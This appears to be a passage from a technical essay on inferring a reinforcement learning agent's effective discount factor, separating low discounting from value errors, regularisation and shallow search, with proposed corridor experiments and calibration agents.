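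When Hopper was trained with the corrected time limits, the critic estimated what would happen after step 200, and the policy learned from those estimates. A language model whose reward comes only at the end of a response gets no such estimate of what happens after the response. Outer selection could still create an incentive that extends across episodes. If files or notes persist between tasks and developers keep the version that does best over a month of use, they will favour agents whose work on one task helps with the next, whatever γ was during training.

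## Telling a low discount factor from value errors and shallow search

At the fork, an exact planner with γ = 0.99 waits up to 68 steps for a reward of 2 instead of taking 1 now. Suppose a trained agent waits at most 34 steps. An observer who assumes exact planning will estimate its γ at about 0.98, a horizon of 50 steps instead of 100. But the agent may discount rewards exactly as the planner does and still not take the longer corridors, because it underestimates their value or because its search stops before reaching the reward.

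The difference matters for predicting how an agent will behave with more experience or more time to plan. An agent with a low discount factor will probably stay impatient, while one held back by value errors or a shallow search may start to wait twice as long.

### How value errors shorten the horizon

If an agent's value estimates are off by about ε, a reward R at a distance of n steps stops guiding its choices once

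γⁿR < ε

With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the discounted reward falls to ε at about 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 458 steps for γ = 0.99. Beyond that distance, the agent can't reliably tell a path that leads to the reward from one that leads to no reward.

This is only a rule of thumb, because the effect of an error depends on the choice the agent faces. At the fork, the alternative to waiting is worth 1, and an error of 0.01 changes the longest wait the agent will accept by about one step. An agent with γ = 0.99 would have to undervalue a 35-step corridor by about 0.4 to refuse it.

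In other situations, a tiny value error is enough to change the agent's action. Suppose an agent is walking towards a reward of 1 and can step back, which delays the reward by two steps. When the reward is n steps away, stepping back lowers the agent's discounted return by γⁿ(1 − γ²). This loss falls below 0.01 at 28 steps for γ = 0.9 and at 69 steps for γ = 0.99, so the far-sighted agent's advantage is much smaller than the rule of thumb suggests. At γ = 0.999 the loss is below 0.01 at every distance. With value errors of that size, the agent may step back and forth right next to its goal, and an observer could easily conclude that it doesn't care about the goal.

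Value errors can also make an agent look more patient than it is. Deep Q-learning tends to overestimate values. Nguyen and colleagues describe a standard remedy, the double deep Q-network, which chooses the best action with one copy of the network and estimates that action's value with another. At the fork, an agent with γ = 0.9 that overestimates the large reward by 50% waits up to 10 steps instead of 6. An observer would then estimate its horizon as 15 or 16 steps instead of 10.

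Some value errors compound with distance in the same way as discounting. If every estimate in the corridor settles 1% below its training target, the shortfalls multiply at each step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 values the corridor almost exactly as an agent with γ = 0.98 would. Changing the corridor length or reward size could not distinguish the two agents. Both have an effective discount factor of 0.98, and only more training or an inspection of the agent's internals could show that one of them is making a mistake.

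### Why a lower discount can produce better behaviour

When values contain errors, an agent trained with a lower γ can do better on tasks with distant rewards than one trained with a higher γ. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained Tetris players using a value function built from a few features of the board. Each removed line adds the same amount to the score no matter when it is removed, so the natural discount factor is 1. The players removed about 4,000 lines per game when trained with γ = 1, and just over 20,000 when trained with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, a horizon of six to eight moves.

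Petrik and Scherrer bound the loss from planning with a lower discount factor γ′ by a sum like the one in Xu and colleagues' theorem, with approximation error in place of limited data. If r is the largest reward and ε is the approximation error as a share of the largest possible value, the total loss is at most

r(γ − γ′)/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)] + 2rγ′ε/(1 − γ′)³

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is lowest at γ′ = 0.77. But the bound is too loose to explain the Tetris result well. At γ′ = 0.9 it allows a loss of 18r, although no policy can lose more than 10r. Petrik and Scherrer acknowledge this and offer another explanation. A Tetris player removes a line only once every 2.5 pieces on average, but the approximation adds an error at every step, so lowering γ removes more error than reward.

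An observer who judged these players' patience by their scores would rank them the wrong way round.

Errors in an agent's model of its environment have a similar effect. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. In each, a planner estimated the rewards and transition probabilities from 5 to 50 short trajectories and planned exactly in its estimated model. They scored the policies in the real environment at γ = 0.99. The best γ for planning rose with more data but stayed below about 0.65 on average.

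Their explanation is overfitting. Suppose the reward function is fixed and has no ties. At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. Near γ = 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in a ten-state, two-action environment can be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, so errors in the model can lead the planner to many more wrong policies. A planner with γ = 0.99 and a poor model may therefore pursue distant rewards that don't exist and miss ones that do. A planner with γ = 0.6 and the same model would then act more like a far-sighted expert. Xu and colleagues later applied the overfitting argument to inverse reinforcement learning.

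### A penalty that acts as a discount

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in one common family of algorithms a lower discount factor is exactly equivalent to a higher one combined with a penalty on large values. The simplest case is a learner that stores one value per state. Suppose that each update pulls V(s) towards r + γV(s′) and also, with a fraction p of the strength, towards zero. The values settle where

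V(s) = (r + γE[V(s′)]) / (1 + p)

The penalised agent learns the same values as an agent with discount factor γ/(1 + p) whose rewards are all divided by 1 + p. Dividing every reward by the same amount doesn't change which action is best, so the penalised agent acts as if its discount factor were γ/(1 + p). With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.02, that discount factor is 0.971, and the horizon falls from 100 steps to 34. At the fork, the penalised agent would wait 23 steps instead of 68, and more training with the same penalty would not change that.

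Designers often add a penalty, usually on the network's weights, to prevent overfitting. Amit and colleagues show that penalising weights is equivalent to lowering the discount factor when the values are stored in a table and the data cover all states equally. The correspondence is looser in a neural network. An observer who finds γ = 0.99 in the training code should still check for such penalties before attributing a short horizon to poor learning.

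They estimated the values of a random policy at γ = 0.99 from limited data on 1,000 random 4 × 4 grids. Using a lower γ in the algorithm reduced the error substantially when data were scarce, and an ordinary penalty on the weights helped about as much. Both helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent took a long time to move between parts of the grid. They then trained simulated robots with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, using 20 random seeds per setting and measuring total undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps of experience, values of γ around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values generally did better, although results varied widely between tasks.

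### Why very low discounts fail in deep reinforcement learning

In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) studied why most deep reinforcement learning systems use discount factors of 0.99 or more if lower ones reduce error. They used a chain of 50 states with a reward at each end. Going left is the best choice in every state at every discount factor, so a failure to go left can't come from a preference for earlier rewards.

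A learner with a separate value for each state found the right policy at every γ. Learners that shared values between neighbouring states did well when γ was above a threshold, but their performance collapsed below it. The threshold was higher when more neighbours shared a value. Each learner could in principle represent the correct values exactly.

Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that the trouble with low discount factors comes from how much the difference in value between the best and second-best action varies between states, not from the difference being too small to learn. When they multiplied all rewards by 100, which makes every difference 100 times as large, the results hardly changed. Adding 100 to all the values, which makes the differences relatively smaller, also had little effect. In a simple chain with one reward, the difference 49 steps further from the reward is 61% as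 large at γ = 0.99 but only 0.6% as large at γ = 0.9. A learner that has the same average error everywhere chooses correctly near the reward but wrongly far from it.

Their remedy is to learn the logarithm of the values, which evens out the differences. This made low discounts work on the chain. On a set of six Atari video games used for tuning, the standard algorithm did best at γ = 0.99 and the logarithmic version at 0.96. A setting k limits the logarithmic method's precision. The smallest value it can represent accurately is about γᵏ, the value of a reward of 1 at a distance of k steps, so choosing k explicitly sets the link between precision and distance in the rule of thumb.

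The chain shows that training with a low γ can produce behaviour that no γ explains. An exact planner with γ = 0.5 would go left from all 50 states, but the learners that failed did not.

Raising γ can also make learning harder. In Nguyen and colleagues' genetic-algorithm task, removing the discount helped deep Q-learning but gave PPO noisy learning signals. Tuning PPO's other settings made training more stable but still did not produce good policies. A training discount of 1 is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead the finished agent will look when it acts.

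### Agents that search only a few steps ahead

A different explanation for a short wait is that the agent plans by searching through possible futures and runs out of time. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate how much search an agent does from its choices alone. They assume that the agent draws a hidden budget b at each step, such as a search depth, and acts on whatever a search of that size recommends. The probability of an action is then

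π(a|s) = Σ_b p(b) π(a|s; b)

The method fits the rewards and the budget probabilities p(b) together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, allowing for any prior assumptions. A search to depth 20 passes through every smaller depth on the way, so one search gives the recommendations for all those budgets, which is faster than running a separate search for each.

The test used five simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used a rough formula to value the places where the search stopped. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly. It also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a model that treated all mistakes as random noise. With the noise model, there was no significant difference between the five agents.

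The test favoured the method because the simulated agents followed exactly the search procedure and valuation formula it assumed. In human chess games, its advantage over an existing method that also used search was much smaller (44.17% of moves against 43.77% when grouping players by skill). More convincingly, the estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game.

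van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, estimated planning depth in a game where two players try to place four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board. In their model, a player judges positions by counting patterns such as three pieces in a row, and repeatedly extends the most promising line of play. The player sometimes overlooks a pattern and stops searching at random. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, explain how to get a depth from this model:

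1. Fit ten parameters to one player's moves, including the weight of each pattern and the probability of stopping after each round of search.
2. Run the fitted model ten times on each of 5,482 positions from real games.
3. Measure the length of the line of play that the model considers best, and average over all runs.

Most players had an estimated planning depth of four to six moves. Over five laboratory sessions, thirty people gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app, and it increased when players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5. The model was fitted only to moves, but its searches also partly predicted how long players took and where they looked, which is better evidence of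 real search than a good fit to the moves.

The estimated search depth depends on the model. Depths of four to six are higher than players' own reports and earlier estimates, and van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the model plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its decision has settled. They also can't rule out that people recognise patterns missing from the model. For example, a player who knows that a certain shape usually wins can play towards a win ten moves away after looking only two moves ahead.

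Holton and colleagues used the model to compare ten patients who had damage in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, with patients who had damage elsewhere and with healthy people. The patients with ventromedial damage planned less deeply and overlooked more patterns. In a simpler two-step task, a larger sample showed little sign of planning in any group and no difference between groups. Short tasks can hide differences in search depth, just as short corridors hide differences in γ.

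Neither of these models has a discount factor. If a player searched deeply but cared little about distant wins, fitting the models would probably give a shallow search depth. Most methods for estimating γ instead assume unlimited planning, so shallow search lowers their estimate of γ. An observer needs a model that includes both search depth and γ, and data that can separate their effects.

### Raising the delayed reward

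A simple way to get such data is to change the size of the delayed reward. No study described here has done this with a trained reinforcement learning agent, so this test and the others below are proposals.

Comparing the longest waits for rewards of 2 and 4, as in the earlier test of constant discounting, also helps here. At γ = 0.99, doubling the reward from 2 to 4 lengthens an exact planner's wait by one half-life, from 68 steps to 137, while an agent whose search stops after 34 steps waits no longer for 4 than for 2. The table shows the exact planner alongside five agents that each wait 34 steps for a reward of 2.

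| Agent | Longest wait for 2 | Longest wait for 4 | γ estimated from the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, exact planner | 68 | 137 | 0.99 |
| γ = 0.98, exact planner | 34 | 68 | 0.98 |
| γ = 0.99, values the delayed reward at 71% of its worth | 34 | 103 | 0.99 |
| γ = 0.99, loses a further 1% of value at every step | 34 | 68 | 0.98 |
| γ = 0.99, searches 34 steps ahead | 34 | 34 | None |
| γ = 0.99, has learned nothing about rewards more than 34 steps away | 34 | 34 | None |

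The increase is more informative than either wait alone. It gives the right γ even for the agent that undervalues the delayed reward, because that error shifts both waits by the same amount. But the test can't distinguish a low discount factor from an error that builds up at every step, or a shallow search from ignorance of distant rewards.

Two reward sizes aren't enough to tell a hyperbolic discounter from an agent that undervalues the reward, because both can wait 34 steps for a reward of 2 and 103 for a reward of 4. For a reward of 8, the hyperbolic discounter would wait 241 steps, while the other agent would wait only 172. A larger reward can also reveal a search limit. An agent with γ = 0.99 and a search depth of 100 waits 68 steps for a reward of 2, as it would with unlimited search, but no more than 100 for any larger reward.

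The agent has to know that the reward has changed. If it observes the reward's size and was trained on many sizes, the experimenter can show it a larger one. Otherwise its behaviour will stay the same and look like shallow search. Retraining with the larger reward solves that problem, but it may also make value errors larger. Multiplying rewards by 100 did not fix the failures of van Seijen's learners, which suggests that their errors grew too. If so, an agent with value errors might not wait any longer after retraining, and the observer would again mistake the cause for shallow search.

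Search depth may also respond to the task. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first plans in a gem-collecting puzzle with planners that looked one to eight steps ahead. The best-fitting planner was usually the shallowest one that could solve the problem. An agent that searched further when more was at stake would wait longer for a larger reward, just as a discounting agent does.

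### Making the search harder without changing the delay

Jacob and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that goes to its favourite goal when the route is easy to find but settles for another goal when the route is harder to find. The best route has the same cost in both cases, so neither discounting nor noise that depends only on an action's true value can explain the difference.

An experimenter could use the same idea at the fork by adding dead ends to the corridor without changing the number of steps to the reward. A search that can examine 100 positions reaches the end of a 100-step corridor with no side branches. If every position offers two continuations, a search that explores them evenly completes only five steps, because six would require examining 126 positions. More selective searches go deeper, but branching still greatly limits their depth. *People use fast and flat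 simulation to reason about new games* adopts van Opheusden and colleagues' model of expert four-in-a-row play, in which 636 rounds of search correspond to a depth of about five moves.

If the agent waits 34 steps in both corridors, the reason is unlikely to be a limit on the number of positions it can examine, though it could be a fixed limit on search depth. If the agent waits less in the branching corridor, its search may be too limited, or it may expect to take wrong turns. The experimenter can check for wrong turns by starting the agent inside the corridor and counting how often it reaches the end.

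### Further training on the test corridors

If an agent refuses long corridors because it has seen too few of them, more experience should make it refuse them less often. The experimenter can test this by continuing training with the original reward and training discount, while making sure that the agent sometimes enters the corridor, since an agent that always takes the small reward can't correct its estimate of the corridor's value.

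Correcting value errors can take a lot of experience. Suppose an agent stores one value per state, starts with all values at zero, and updates each state once per trip as it passes through. The reward's effect on the values then moves back by only one state per trip. In a corridor of 60 steps, the value of entering doesn't change until the agent has made about 60 trips. A short training run that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged is therefore weak evidence of a low discount factor.

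If the longest wait rises from 34 steps and levels off near 68, the original estimate was too low and γ = 0.99 fits the trained agent better. If it stays at 34 after long training, the training discount may be 0.98, a penalty on large values may be acting as an extra discount, or the network may be unable to represent the correct values. A rise doesn't rule out shallow search as the cause of the low estimate, because a shallow searcher can learn to value the positions where its search ends and then act on rewards far beyond them. Further training also changes the agent, so using a different discount factor from the original would teach the agent that factor instead of revealing its own.

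### Comparison with an exact planner

When the environment is small enough to solve, the observer can compute the best action in every state for each candidate γ and see where the agent deviates. The most useful states are those where the same action is best for every γ above zero, as in van Seijen's chain. For example, the agent might choose between a corridor that ends in a reward and an equally long one that ends in nothing. If it chooses correctly when the corridors are 30 steps long but at random when they are 60, a low γ alone can't explain the failure, because an exact planner with any γ above zero would still choose the rewarded corridor.

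Random choice makes these causes harder to tell apart. A softmax agent with γ = 0.9 and temperature α = 0.1 would choose a reward of 2 that is 60 steps away over no reward only 51% of the time, because the discounted reward is small compared with the temperature. The observer should therefore estimate the temperature first.

Comparing states with the same delays and rewards can also reveal behavior that discounting doesn't explain. Suppose the agent waits in a 30-step corridor with grey walls but not in one with green walls. No single γ explains both choices, so the agent must misjudge the value of one of the corridors or be optimizing something other than the stated reward. If the agent treats all corridors of the same length alike, it may still make errors that depend on distance, which are the errors that look most like discounting.

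An observer with access to the agent's critic can also check how its values change with distance from the reward. In a correct critic, the logarithm of the value falls linearly with distance, and the slope gives the discount factor. If the values level off beyond some distance, the critic has reached the limit of its precision. A straight line that is steeper than expected could come from either compounding errors or a lower discount factor. In methods such as PPO, the critic helps train the policy but doesn't choose actions, so the policy may act on a different horizon from the critic's.

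### Calibration on agents with known discounts

The remaining ambiguity comes from not knowing how a given training discount affects behaviour in practice. The experimenter can measure this by training calibration agents with known discounts, such as 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, and the same architecture, reward and amount of experience as the agent under study. The experimenter then runs the same corridor tests on these agents and compares their results with the unknown agent's.

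If agents trained at 0.99 typically wait 34 steps for a reward of 2, a 34-step wait by the unknown agent is no reason to think it was trained at 0.98. If agents trained at 0.98 and 0.99 both wait 34 steps, the test can't tell those settings apart. The test requires several agents per discount, because training runs with the same settings can differ a lot. Amit and colleagues used 20 runs per setting for this reason.

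Jacob and colleagues' maze experiment is a small version of this procedure, with known search depths instead of known discounts. A fuller set of calibration agents would vary both search depth and discount, and include some agents with too little training or with penalties on large values. The experimenter could then see which combinations of causes produce the same waits for rewards of 2, 4 and 8, and which of those combinations can be distinguished using the branching corridors.

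Waiting times may not rise steadily with the training discount. Van Seijen's learners failed below a threshold in γ, and Petrik and Scherrer's Tetris players did worse at γ = 1 than at 0.84. The same behaviour could therefore match two different training discounts. The comparison also depends on how well the calibration agents resemble the unknown agent, and an observer with only trajectories may not know that agent's architecture or how long it trained. Some recent methods, such as *AdaGamma* (2026), let the discount vary from state to state, so an agent trained that way has no single training discount to recover.
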